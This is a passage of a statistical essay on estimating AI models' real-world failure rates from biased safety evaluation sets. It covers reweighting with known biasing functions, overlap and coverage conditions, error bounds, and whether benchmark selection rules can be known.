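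Two samples also don't have to contain any of the same items, and two collections of prompts rarely share one word for word. Overlap depends on which items the rules could have admitted, so a developer checks it by evaluating each sample's biasing function on the items in the other samples. Clémençon and colleagues handled the same problem with photographs by defining $\omega$ on a few summary features of an image instead of its individual pixels. The invented example does this by making $\omega$ depend only on a prompt's type. This assumes that, within a type, each set's rule treats all prompts alike.

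Gill and Wellner explain that for samples a developer has already drawn, the connections must also run in both directions. Set 1 must contain at least one prompt that could have entered set 2, and set 2 must contain at least one that could have entered set 1. If set 1 had contained only ten prompts, there would have been a 39% chance that none was borderline. If that happened, the equations would have no finite solution. A program would keep raising $\hat\Omega_1/\hat\Omega_2$ without limit, and the risk estimate would fall towards 0.1%, the failure rate of ordinary prompts alone.

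Users may not learn from the software that the condition has failed. Laforgue and Clémençon advise users to compute the weights without checking the graph first. They note that if the graph is not connected, the algorithm will return one of many solutions. They also suggest using the size of the slope to detect when the search has not converged. This is poor advice for estimating deployment risk. When set 2 contains only dangerous prompts, $D$ has the same value everywhere in the example, so the slope is zero at every point and any starting guess counts as a solution. A program that starts with equal constants stops immediately, gives all 2,000 prompts the same weight and reports a risk of 10.1%. Checking the graph would have exposed the problem, and it takes little effort for a handful of evaluation sets.

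The same difficulty arises in economics and epidemiology. In choice-based sampling, economists sample separately from the people who made each choice, and in a case-control study, epidemiologists sample separately from people with and without a disease. Gill and Wellner show that the samples cannot identify the population because such groups do not overlap. The samples can still be used to estimate some comparisons, such as the ratio of the odds of disease between people with different characteristics, but not the overall rate of disease.

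Gill and Wellner describe two remedies. One is to obtain each group's share of the population from another source, as the economists Manski and Lerman did in 1977 when they assumed that the researcher knew what share of the population made each choice. The other is to add a random sample of the whole population, which overlaps with every group. A developer could draw 1,000 prompts from all traffic and combine them with the 1,000 dangerous ones. About ten of the random prompts would be dangerous, so the estimated share of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Gill and Wellner also prove that, in this design, the samples from separate groups add nothing to the precision of the shares. Adding more dangerous prompts would therefore make the estimate of the 20% failure rate more precise, but not the estimate of the 1% share.

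### Traffic that no sample covers

Besides overlapping, the samples must together cover all of the traffic. The formula for recovering $P$ divides by the pooled density, which is possible only if every item that can occur in deployment has at least one positive $\omega_k$. Clémençon and Laforgue state this condition as the requirement that the supports of the $P_k$ together make up the support of $P$.

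If both teams had discarded dangerous prompts, the algorithm would have run normally and reported a risk of 0.27%. That figure is correct for the 99% of traffic that the samples cover, but the missing 1% accounts for 43% of all failures. The developer could not tell from the samples how much traffic was missing. Gill and Wellner point out that data from a single restricted sample do not identify the share of the population it covers.

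Ordinary importance weighting has a stricter support condition because it requires one sample to cover the whole target population. Set 1 gives dangerous prompts a probability of zero, so their importance weight would be 1% divided by zero. Set 2 has the same problem with ordinary prompts. Even someone who knows the traffic shares exactly cannot correct either set by itself, but they can correct the pool. The weights in the worked example are ordinary importance weights for the pooled distribution, and Vardi's equations provide a way to calculate them without knowing the shares.

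### Selection that depends on the response

The earlier importance weights were derived under covariate shift, which is the special case of the biasing-function model in which $\omega$ depends only on the prompt. Since an item $z$ also includes the response, $\omega$ may depend on the response alone or on both. Clémençon and colleagues make the same point about images, where selection can depend on the picture, its label or both.

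Suppose a company reviews 10,000 responses from the invented traffic, 47 of which are failures. It records every failure but only one in a hundred of the acceptable responses, chosen at random. The biasing function is therefore 1 for a failure and 0.01 for an acceptable response. The record will contain all 47 failures and about 100 acceptable responses, so its raw failure rate is about 32%.

Weighting by type of prompt does not correct this. Among ordinary prompts, the record contains 9 failures and about 90 acceptable responses, so their failure rate in the record is 9%, while the true rate is 0.1%. Even with the correct traffic shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the weighted average is 15%. Weighting by $1/\omega$ instead counts each failure once and each acceptable response a hundred times, which gives 47 failures in about 10,000 responses, or 0.47%.

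A developer can use the same record to estimate a new model's deployment risk by having the new model answer each recorded prompt and averaging its failures with the same weights. The weights still depend on the old model's responses, because those determined which prompts the company kept. If the company had kept only the failures, $\omega$ would be zero for every acceptable response, and the record would not satisfy the support condition. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts have this gap because they consist of prompts that had earlier induced misbehaviour. To fill it, a developer would need another sample that includes conversations in which the earlier models behaved well, along with enough of their failures to connect the two samples.

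## What do the guarantees promise, and what do they leave out?

Gill, Vardi and Wellner proved that Vardi's estimate approaches the true population as the samples grow. That is an asymptotic result, and it gives no margin of error for a pool of, say, 2,000 prompts. A non-asymptotic result bounds the error at a finite sample size, with a stated probability. Hoeffding's inequality is a simple example. If $\hat R$ is the failure rate in a random sample of $n$ independent responses from deployment, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

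$$|\hat R - R| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, whatever the true rate. Laforgue and Clémençon prove bounds for the corrected estimate that also shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Bounds for one model and for many

An evaluator who tests a finished model needs their Proposition 18, which covers a single rule chosen without reference to the samples. With probability greater than $1-\delta$,

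$$|\hat R - R| \le \frac{C_1\sqrt{K\log(16K^3/\delta)} + C_2K^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the whole pool and $K$ is the number of samples in it. Quadrupling $n$ halves the margin. The margin grows slowly as the confidence level rises, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. With two samples, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens the first term by about a fifth. The second term comes from the gap between the actual sample sizes and the fixed proportions the theory assumes, so it vanishes if a developer sets the proportions in advance. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the biasing functions, the relative sizes of the samples and how much they overlap.

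For a given $n$, splitting the pool into more samples widens the margin. In the published version, Clémençon and Laforgue add that the number of samples, $K$, must grow more slowly than $n$, because otherwise the samples stay too small to be reliable. AIR-BENCH has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, so a developer who treated each category as a separate sample would have an average of about 18 prompts in each.

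The bound also assumes that the items in each sample are independent draws, but about two thirds of AIR-BENCH's prompts are rewrites of the other third. If a model tends to fail on all versions of a prompt or on none, the full benchmark provides little more information than its roughly 1,900 original prompts alone.

Proposition 18 no longer applies if a developer uses the same prompts to pick the safest of many models, because the winner may owe part of its low score to luck. Theorem 12 deals with this by bounding the largest error over a whole class of rules, which the symbol $\theta$ indexes:

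$$\sup_{\theta}|\hat R(\theta) - R(\theta)| \le \frac{C_1\sqrt{K\log(16\,C_0K^3n^{r/2}/\delta)} + C_2K^{3/2} + C_3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The numbers $C_0$ and $r$ measure how varied the rules in the class are. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta - K^2e^{-c_0n}$, where the last term allows for samples that do not connect. Laforgue and Clémençon need this result because a training algorithm may search through infinitely many rules. An evaluator with twenty finished models can instead apply Proposition 18 to each, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/20$. The same adjustment to Hoeffding's inequality would widen its margin at 10,000 responses from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

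### How the error depends on overlap

Laforgue and Clémençon call it remarkable that their learning rate is of the same order as the rate without selection bias. This comparison covers only the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constants multiplying that factor may be much larger than for an unbiased sample, and Clémençon and colleagues warn that the constants "heavily depend" on overlap.

The proof of Proposition 18 gives formulas for these constants, which we can apply to the two evaluation sets in the earlier example. Set 1 had 1,000 ordinary and borderline prompts, set 2 had 1,000 borderline and dangerous ones, and the true deployment risk was 0.47%. Even with the most favourable intermediate values, $C_1$ is more than 100 billion. The pool would need more than $10^{23}$ prompts to bring the margin at 95% confidence below 100 percentage points, and a margin wider than that rules out nothing.

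The method's actual error is far smaller. A direct calculation for the same 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, slightly below the 0.15 points for a random sample of that size. The bound is loose because the proof assumes the worst case at each of several steps and multiplies the results. The bound is useful as proof that the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a developer could not report it as a margin of error.

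The published version makes the role of overlap more explicit. It uses two quantities, after scaling each biasing function so that it never exceeds 1. The first, $\kappa$, is the share of the deployment distribution that two connected samples can both reach. The second, $\varepsilon$, is the smallest value above zero that any biasing function takes. Clémençon and Laforgue show that the equations for the normalising constants have a unique solution with probability at least

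$$1 - 2(K-1)\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\underline{\lambda}\,(\kappa\varepsilon)^2\,n\right)$$

where $\underline{\lambda}$ is a lower limit on each sample's share of the pool. In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.09 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. About 1,800 prompts are then enough to guarantee a unique solution with 95% probability. If the two sets shared only 0.1% of traffic, the same guarantee would take nearly 15 million, because the overlap enters as a square. A small $\varepsilon$ has the same effect. If one of the rules kept a certain kind of response only one time in a hundred, $\varepsilon$ would be at most 0.01, and the number of prompts would rise by a factor of 10,000.

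This bound is also conservative. If the overlap is 0.1% of traffic, set 1 would need only about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one that could also have entered set 2. But a single shared prompt, though enough to make the solution unique, would give a very imprecise comparison of the two sets' scales. To keep the relative error from this source to about 10%, set 1 would need about 100 shared prompts, or about 100,000 prompts in all.

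In the original example, set 1 contains about 91 borderline prompts that link it to set 2, and the estimated share of dangerous prompts in traffic is 1%, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If set 2's rule admitted only a tenth of borderline prompts, set 1 would contain about nine linking prompts and the standard error would rise to 0.33 points, even though neither set would be smaller.

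A developer cannot calculate $\kappa$ in advance because it is a share of the traffic that the method is supposed to estimate. Clémençon and Laforgue acknowledge that checking the overlap condition exactly would require the unknown distribution, although the data show whether the samples connect. To get a usable margin of error, a developer would therefore have to rely on large-sample theory or repeated resampling of the data, both of which are unreliable when the pool contains only a few failures.

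### Rare failures need large samples

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policy on sexual content in 0.07% of ChatGPT turns. A sample of 10,000 responses gives an error of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or one percentage point, about fourteen times the forecast rate. An evaluator would need about 376 million responses to reduce Hoeffding's margin to a tenth of that rate.

Hoeffding's inequality is needlessly pessimistic here because it allows for a failure rate of one half, where a sample varies most. For a random sample and a rare failure, the relative standard error is a better guide:

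$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{R} = \sqrt{\frac{1-R}{nR}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nR}}$$

The product $nR$ is the expected number of failures in the sample, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, no matter how rare failures are.

| True failure rate | Random responses needed for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 |
| 0.07% | about 143,000 |
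| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 100 million |

Smaller samples can still rule out high failure rates. If none of 10,000 random responses is a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. But the evaluator could not tell whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, because even at the higher rate, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

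These figures are for samples that need no correction. Reweighting doesn't remove the problem, though a developer can reduce it by designing the sample for that purpose. In the two-set example, ordinary prompts make up 90% of traffic and fail 0.1% of the time, so the 909 ordinary prompts in the pool contain 0.9 failures on average and have a 40% chance of containing none. Each failure among them adds 0.1 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.47%, and variation in the number of these failures accounts for about two thirds of the estimate's variance. Adding dangerous prompts to set 2 would not reduce that part of the variance.

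### Experiments with a small unbiased sample

Laforgue and Clémençon tested the correction by training prediction rules on biased data and measuring how well the rules predicted new cases. This is indirect evidence for an evaluator, because none of these experiments compares an estimate of risk with the true risk.

The first test used the Boston housing data, where the task is to predict a house's price from attributes such as its number of rooms. The training data combined 250 of the cheaper houses with 50 drawn at random from houses of every price. The second test used the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The pool contained 5,900 people with more years of education and 100 drawn at random from everyone. A further test on the same data combined 9,900 middle-aged people with 100 drawn at random.

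The table compares training on the uncorrected pool, on the corrected pool and on the small random sample alone. The Boston figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better, and the Adult figures are prediction scores, so higher is better. The corrected result for education comes from the slides by Clémençon and Laforgue, and the other results come from the 2019 paper.

| Data and learning method | Uncorrected pool | Corrected pool | Random sample alone |
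|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, support vector regression | 98.6 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Adult by education, logistic regression | 64.0 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| Adult by age, logistic regression | 78.7 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| Adult by age, random forest | 83.5 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

The correction beat the uncorrected pool every time, and by almost 16 points in the education test. In the Boston and education tests, it beat the random sample alone by much less. Fifty random houses did practically as well as the corrected pool of 300, with a difference of 0.3 compared with a spread of about 15 between runs. In the age tests, the correction improved more on the random sample (2.9 and 3.6 points) than on the uncorrected pool (2.2 and 0.6 points).

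For safety evaluations, the comparison with the random sample matters more. A random sample satisfies the support condition by itself and overlaps with every other sample. These tests show that biased data can usefully supplement a random sample, but they don't address the situation of a developer who has only chosen prompts. A developer with a random sample of traffic can already estimate deployment risk directly from it, though less precisely than with the biased data added.

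In the education test, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 42.7 on the uncorrected pool, 43.6 on the corrected pool and 22.2 on the random sample. If these are percentages of correct answers to a yes-or-no question, all three are worse than guessing at random. In the age test, the same method scored 80.5 after training on a random sample of the same size. The random-forest results for education are therefore not good evidence for or against the correction.

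Laforgue and Clémençon present both Adult tests as cases that covariate shift cannot handle. For the education test, they argue that income varies with age differently at different levels of education. But covariate shift requires the distribution of income to stay the same given all the inputs. If education is one of the inputs, selecting people by education meets this requirement, and ordinary importance weighting would apply. The Boston test better shows the method's generality because its selection depends on price, the outcome itself.

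Some experiments with artificial data used no random sample. Laforgue and Clémençon generated points in three dimensions and trained four kinds of model to predict each point's distance from the centre. In one test, they combined a sample of points close to the centre with a sample that excluded only the very closest, so about 8% of the population could appear in either sample. The correction reduced the mean squared error of linear regression from 0.70 to 0.46, the same as in a similar test where it was trained only on random points. Two of the other three models also improved, while support vector regression got about 1% worse. So the correction can work with biased samples alone when they overlap well and the experimenter knows exactly how each was selected.

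The correction can also increase error. In another test, which combined many points from a narrow band with a small random sample, it more than doubled the error of support vector regression, from 0.015 to 0.038, although Laforgue and Clémençon describe such losses as small. Training on the random sample alone gave 0.030. If the band supplied 900 points and the random sample 100, as in a parallel test they describe in more detail, only about 92 points represented the 92% of the population outside the band. The pool's effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give the same precision, would then be about 110 instead of 1,000.

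### Biasing functions known only approximately

All of these results assume that the biasing functions are exactly right. Clémençon and Laforgue defend the assumption by arguing that people often do know how their data arose, for instance which kinds of people tend to answer a questionnaire. In their later paper with Vogel, Clémençon and colleagues call exact knowledge "extremely rare" outside special cases such as randomised controlled trials, and they prove that approximate knowledge can be enough. Suppose a developer replaces each $\omega_k$ with an approximation $\hat\omega_k$ that satisfies

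$$|\hat\omega_k(z) - \omega_k(z)| \le \frac{C_\omega}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for every item $z$. The error of the trained rule then still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, with larger constants. The proof bounds the largest error over the whole class of rules, so the result also covers the evaluation of a single finished model.

This condition is stricter than the word "approximate" suggests. If $C_\omega$ is 1, the biasing functions, which range from 0 to 1, must be right to within 0.01 for a pool of 10,000 items and to within 0.001 for a pool of a million. Developers can meet the condition when they know the form of the rule and need to estimate only a few numbers from the data, such as a cut-off or the size of each class. The condition does not allow for an error that stays the same however much data they collect.

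Clémençon and colleagues tested the idea on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR10, which has ten classes of object, and CIFAR100, which has a hundred. They divided the classes into five groups and built five datasets. Each dataset took most of its images from one group and a share $\gamma$ from the next, so $\gamma$ controlled how much the datasets overlapped. They estimated the biasing functions from the number of images of each class in each dataset, then trained a neural network on the reweighted pool.

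| Overlap $\gamma$ | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 62.0% |
| 0.01 | 90.5% | 63.7% |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.2 | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Original training set, no correction | 92.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy generally rose with overlap. On CIFAR100, results also varied much more between runs at the smallest overlap than at 0.1. But on average, the five datasets combined already had the target's mix of classes, so the ideal correction was to leave the weights equal. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy the procedure loses when there is nothing to correct, not how much bias it can remove. Some of that loss is not due to the procedure, because the researchers drew images with replacement and the pool lacked some of the originals.

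The estimated biasing functions also relied on information about the target population. To work out how strongly a dataset favours a class, one must know the class's share of both the dataset and the target population. Clémençon and colleagues assumed that all classes were equally common in the target population. They acknowledge that anyone who knows these proportions can reweight the images accurately without the method. The equivalent for a safety benchmark would be to assume each prompt type's share of traffic, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

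In a second experiment, Clémençon and colleagues sorted images into eight datasets by the colour around the edges, with $\gamma$ controlling how far each dataset extended beyond its own range of colours. With datasets of equal size, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 54.9% at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 80.4% at $\gamma = 1$, and it was 79.9% at $\gamma = 10$. With datasets of unequal size, the figures were 32.5%, 61.9% and 60.5%. The higher accuracy may be due to greater overlap, but it may also be due to weaker selection bias. At $\gamma = 10$, every image's chance of selection was at least 70% of the maximum, so each dataset was close to a random sample and there was little bias to correct. They set out to compare the correction with simple pooling in the unequal case, but they report accuracies only for the correction, so the results don't show whether it helped.

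Their theorem also does not cover the colour experiment. The true biasing functions declined gradually with distance from a dataset's range of colours, but the approximations were 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and collecting more images would not have eliminated that difference.

An error of this kind can badly distort an estimate of deployment risk. Suppose the team behind set 1 threw out half of the borderline prompts it found, as well as all the dangerous ones, and kept no record of doing so. The developer would still set $\omega_1$ to 1 for both ordinary and borderline prompts. As the samples grew, the corrected estimate would approach 0.29% instead of 0.47%. The developer could not detect the mistake from the mix of prompts, because a different set of traffic shares, with fewer borderline and dangerous prompts, would fit both samples perfectly.

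## Can the biasing function be known for prompts that developers chose?

The error bounds for the biasing-function method hold only if the developer knows each biasing function exactly or almost exactly. Clémençon and Laforgue anticipate the objection that this requirement is too strict. They reply that no learning method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the data were selected, and that having that understanding is "far from uncommon" in practice.

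Other statisticians agree with the first part of this reply. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) write in *Learning from a Biased Sample* that learning from a sample is impossible if nothing links it to the target population. This shows that every method needs some knowledge of that link, but not that developers have it. Statisticians agree less about the second part, which is a claim about practice. Bertail, Clémençon and colleagues (2021) call it "unrealistic" in *Learning from Biased Data* to suppose that anyone knows the importance weights exactly.

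For safety evaluations, the answer depends on how the prompts entered the set.

| How prompts entered the set | What the developer knows about ω | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from logs, with recorded probabilities | Its exact value for every logged item | Traffic missing from the logs |
| A recorded filter | Its value for any item, by running the filter | ω is zero for everything the filter rejected |
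| Failures of an earlier model | Its form, which depends on that model's failure probabilities | Estimating those probabilities |
| Volunteers who shared their chats | The terms on which people took part | Who volunteers, and what they use the service for |
| People or models who wrote them | Usually nothing | Nobody sampled from a population |

Many prompt sets pass through several of these stages. The overall ω is then the product of a prompt's relative chances at each stage, so a developer can't calculate it without knowing every factor. A developer who samples WildChat at random, for example, knows each prompt's chance of being drawn from WildChat but not its chance of being drawn from ChatGPT traffic as a whole.

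### Logs and recorded filters

A developer who draws prompts at random from its own logs knows ω because it set the probabilities. In Williams and colleagues' deployment simulations, ω is the same for every eligible user message and zero for the traffic they excluded. The probabilities need not be equal. Clémençon and Laforgue give the example of stratified sampling, in which a researcher divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. The researcher controls the groups, so they know the biasing functions.

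Later processing can destroy knowledge of the biasing function, ω. Suppose 10,000 users send the same greeting, and the developer removes duplicates before sampling. The greeting now appears once, just like a request that only one user made, so ω is 1/10,000 for each original copy of the greeting and 1 for the request. The developer can correct for this only if it kept the counts.

Filters are nearly as good as random draws if the developer records them. Suppose a company runs a classifier over its traffic and keeps every conversation that scores at least 0.8 for risk. It can find ω for any conversation by running the classifier again and checking the score, provided it has the exact version and cut-off. But ω is no longer known if staff also removed some conversations by hand without recording why.

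Such a set provides no information about failures in conversations that scored below 0.8. To cover them, the company could also keep a random one in a thousand of those conversations, so that ω would be 1 above the cut-off and 0.001 below it. This is easy while the traffic is still in the logs but impossible once the company has deleted it.

Nearly half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used stated rules to filter items from a larger set. But for many benchmarks, that set is an exam, an older benchmark or a collection of web pages. The rules then give ω relative to that source, which may differ greatly from what users ask.

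### Prompts on which an earlier model failed

For sets such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, ω depends on the earlier model. Write $r_{\text{old}}(x)$ for the probability that the old model fails on prompt $x$. If the developer sampled $m$ responses to each prompt and kept the prompts with at least one failure, then

$$\omega(x) = 1 - \left(1 - r_{\text{old}}(x)\right)^m$$

With one response per prompt, as in ordinary traffic, $\omega(x)$ is simply $r_{\text{old}}(x)$. The correct weight for each prompt is then proportional to $1/r_{\text{old}}(x)$.

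This works well in principle. In the invented traffic, a set of the old model's failures had 19% ordinary prompts, 38% borderline and 43% dangerous. Weighting these by 1,000, 50 and 5, the inverses of the old model's failure rates, recovers the true shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. The set contains no conversation in which the old model behaved well, but that doesn't matter here because the new model will answer every prompt afresh. The developer needs only the prompts and the old model's failure probabilities.

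Those probabilities are hard to estimate, especially for the prompts that most affect the result. If the old model fails on a prompt once in a thousand attempts, the developer needs about 100,000 new responses to estimate that rate to within 10%. With 100 responses, the developer has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, which would make the estimated weight infinite. The developer must also leave the original failure out of the estimate, since every prompt in the set has one.

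Small errors in the developer's failure rates have large effects on the estimated risk. Suppose a new model has the same true failure rates as the old one, but the developer puts the rate for ordinary prompts at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The weight on those prompts falls from 1,000 to 500, and the new model's estimated deployment risk rises from 0.47% to 0.77%.

The calculation also assumes that the old model is still available and that the developer noticed all failures equally often. If reviewers or users missed some kinds of failure more than others, ω also includes their chance of noticing each kind.

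For prompts on which the old model never failed, ω is zero, so reweighting cannot correct for their absence. This matters when a new model misbehaves in a new way. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a set built from the failures of earlier models would have contained the relevant prompts only by chance.

OpenAI's published descriptions don't establish what rule it used to choose prompts. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called the conversations in this type of evaluation "representative of production data". In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, it described them as representative of challenging examples, built around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Williams and colleagues describe them as prompts that had induced misbehaviour. A response can be less than ideal without being misbehaviour, so these descriptions imply different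 biasing functions. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports a separate evaluation with representative prompts, so it doesn't rely on reweighting.

### Conversations that volunteers shared

In WildChat, ω for a given kind of conversation is the relative chance that someone who wanted to have that conversation would have it there. That depends on who accepted the offer of free access and what they used it for. Someone might ask a free public service for a short story but keep questions about their health for a private account, so even a complete profile of the volunteers would not be enough to determine ω.

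Even the direction of the bias is hard to guess. People who want help with a crime may avoid a service that publishes chats, or they may prefer one that isn't tied to their usual account. Researchers who enjoy testing a model's limits may be especially keen to take part. In the invented traffic, the true deployment risk is 0.47%. The shared chats would have a failure rate of 0.31% if people with dangerous prompts were a fifth as likely as others to volunteer, or 1.2% if they were five times as likely, and neither dataset would look obviously wrong.

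Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter prompts and vote on which of two models answered better, has the same problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the Arena's prompts as closer to real use than those of a fixed test, but notes that they reflect the site's own users. The paper recommends reweighting the prompts to match the target deployment, which would require weights that describe the target population.

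Researchers can lack important information about who answers a health survey, although Clémençon and Laforgue suggest that they may know what kinds of people answer a questionnaire. Sahoo and colleagues describe an online survey of US households that gave implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression during the pandemic, compared with a telephone survey. Researchers suspected that respondents differed from the general population in demographics, location and unmeasured psychological characteristics.

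Online surveys also overestimated how many people had been vaccinated. People without a college education were under-represented by at least 20 percentage points. Statisticians can correct for this because they know how common a college education is. People who distrust health authorities may have been under-represented too, but the researchers could not adjust for distrust because they could not observe it. Similarly, if a prompt dataset records users' countries and languages but not their reasons for using the service, researchers cannot adjust for those reasons.

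### Prompts that somebody wrote

The biasing-function method assumes that each sample comes from the deployment distribution, with some items more likely to be included than others. Prompts written for a benchmark do not come from that distribution. For example, language models and human experts produced the AIR-BENCH prompts rather than selecting them from a collection of user prompts.

Some prompts that developers write may never occur in deployment. The equation that defines the biasing function ω divides a prompt's probability in the sample by its probability in deployment, so ω is undefined for a written prompt whose deployment probability is zero. Someone who already knew the distribution of traffic could give such a prompt an importance weight of zero, but the biasing-function method has to infer the traffic from the samples, so it would wrongly treat the prompt as part of real use.

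Most written prompts could probably occur in deployment. For those prompts ω exists, but it is the ratio of the chance that a writer produces the prompt to the chance that a user sends it, and the developer knows neither. Writers also try not to repeat themselves, so their prompts are not the independent draws that the error bounds require.

Evaluators who need weights sometimes use whatever figures they have. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that needs an operational profile. Its experiments lack operational data, so they assume that each area of use is as common as its share of the benchmark items. The paper says it does not mean to suggest that such stand-ins suit real deployments. The size of a dataset mostly reflects how many questions its makers could write or collect.

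One could try to recover ω by comparing the text of benchmark prompts with that of user queries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, one based on the words in each prompt and the other on numerical representations of its meaning. On the word-based measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to user queries. On the meaning-based measure, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

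These figures show that the benchmarks cover a narrow range and do not represent ordinary use. However, ω cannot be calculated from them, because randomly sampled user conversations about a single topic would also be more similar to each other than to other traffic. Kaur notes that the benchmarks may still be close to the prompts that real attackers send. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

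### Why the benchmark alone cannot settle the question

A developer who doesn't know ω might hope to learn it from the results. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the prompts in a very large set. For simplicity, assume that it always fails on some prompts and never fails on the others. Let $c$ be the number of times as likely a failing prompt was to enter the set as a safe one, and let $f$ be the failure rate in the set. Selection multiplies the odds of failure by $c$:

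$$\frac{f}{1-f} = c \cdot \frac{R}{1-R}$$

Here $f$ is 0.2, so the left-hand side is 1/4. Each value of $c$ then implies a different deployment risk $R$.

| Selection | $c$ | Implied deployment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Favours failures 53 to 1 | 53 | 0.47% |
| Favours failures 10 to 1 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Favours neither | 1 | 20% |
| Favours passes 4 to 1 | 1/4 | 50% |

In every row, one prompt in five produces a failure, so the developer cannot use the results to choose between the rows. A team that searched for a model's weaknesses might well have favoured failures 53 to 1. A set of old, well-known attacks might favour passes, because the developer has had time to train its models against them. Nobody believes that a widely used assistant fails on half of all prompts, but the reason is experience with the assistant, not the benchmark.

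Statisticians say that a quantity is not identified when even unlimited data of the same kind would leave it undetermined. The general proof takes only a few lines. Let $q(x)$ be the distribution of prompts in the set, and suppose the developer knows it perfectly. Pick any distribution $p'(x)$ that gives every prompt in the set a positive probability, and define

$$\omega'(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p'(x)}, \qquad \Omega' = \sum_x p'(x)\,\omega'(x) = \sum_x q(x) = 1$$

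Selecting prompts from $p'$ with the biasing function $\omega'$ produces the distribution

$$\frac{p'(x)\,\omega'(x)}{\Omega'} = q(x)$$

which is exactly what the developer observes. Since $p'$ was arbitrary, the set is compatible with any deployment distribution that includes its prompts. If $p'$ also includes many prompts that are not in the set, the risk could be almost anything.

A larger set would give the developer a more precise estimate of $q$ but no information about which $p'$ is correct. More benchmarks would not help either, even if they overlap heavily, because the same argument applies to $K$ sets with $\omega'_k(x) = q_k(x)/p'(x)$ for each. Vardi's method avoids the problem only because its biasing functions are known, which rules out every $p'$ but one when the samples connect and cover all of the traffic.

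Assuming that selection depended only on the type of prompt helps somewhat. In the equal-thirds benchmark, a developer could then learn each type's failure rate exactly (0.1%, 2% and 20%). But without knowing each type's share of traffic, the developer could only place the deployment risk somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. An assumption about how strong the selection can be would narrow the range further, but it has to come from outside the benchmark.

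A perfect score has the same limitation. Kaur calculates that if a model passes all 520 prompts in a set the size of AdvBench, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57%. This bound applies to the distribution that the prompts represent, and the model's failures could all lie in a region that the benchmark almost never samples but that makes up nearly all of the traffic. Kaur concludes that without an assumption linking the benchmark distribution to the deployment distribution, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Such an extreme mismatch is unlikely for a popular assistant, but again the benchmark doesn't provide the evidence for this.

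### Defining the biasing function on a few features

One reply is that the developer could define ω on a few features of a prompt, such as its topic, language, length and use of a known jailbreak, rather than on every possible text. Clémençon and colleagues took this approach with photographs. It would especially help with prompts written for the benchmark, because users may never send their exact wording but do send requests on the same topics.

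The approach replaces knowledge of ω for each text with an assumption. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the features of a prompt. Among prompts with the same features, the average failure probability must be the same in the benchmark as in traffic:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x) \mid \varphi(x)] = \mathbb{E}_p[r(x) \mid \varphi(x)]$$

Developers who look for difficult prompts are likely to violate this assumption. They choose the prompts on a given topic that are most likely to cause a failure, and difficulty is not one of the features. Sahoo and colleagues make the general point that analysts can adjust for selection on observed attributes, but the effect of selection on unobserved ones is "truly unidentified from data".

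Adding features makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer prompts for each combination. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. If AIR-BENCH's 5,694 prompts were spread evenly over them, each combination would have five or six prompts, far too few to estimate a low failure rate.

The developer also has to find ω for each combination. This requires knowing how common each combination is in the target population, as with the photo classes in the CIFAR experiments. A developer with no access to traffic would have to get those shares from someone else.

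Bertail and colleagues describe a method that needs less information. They assume that the importance weights follow a formula with a few unknown parameters, and that some averages for the target population are available. They choose the parameters so that the weighted sample matches those averages as closely as possible, then use the resulting weights to estimate the risk. They point out that internet companies already publish summary statistics about search queries while keeping individual searches confidential. An AI company could publish similar statistics about prompts while keeping individual prompts confidential.

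The published averages must be enough to determine the weights, an assumption Bertail and colleagues state explicitly. In the invented traffic, suppose a company reveals only that 90% of prompts are ordinary. The other tenth could be entirely borderline, which gives a deployment risk of 0.29%, or entirely dangerous, which gives 2.09%. A formula that fixed the ratio between the borderline and dangerous weights would produce a single answer, but its accuracy would depend on whether the formula was right. If the company also revealed that 1% of prompts were dangerous, the developer could calculate the shares exactly without a formula.

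### Learning the weights with a classifier

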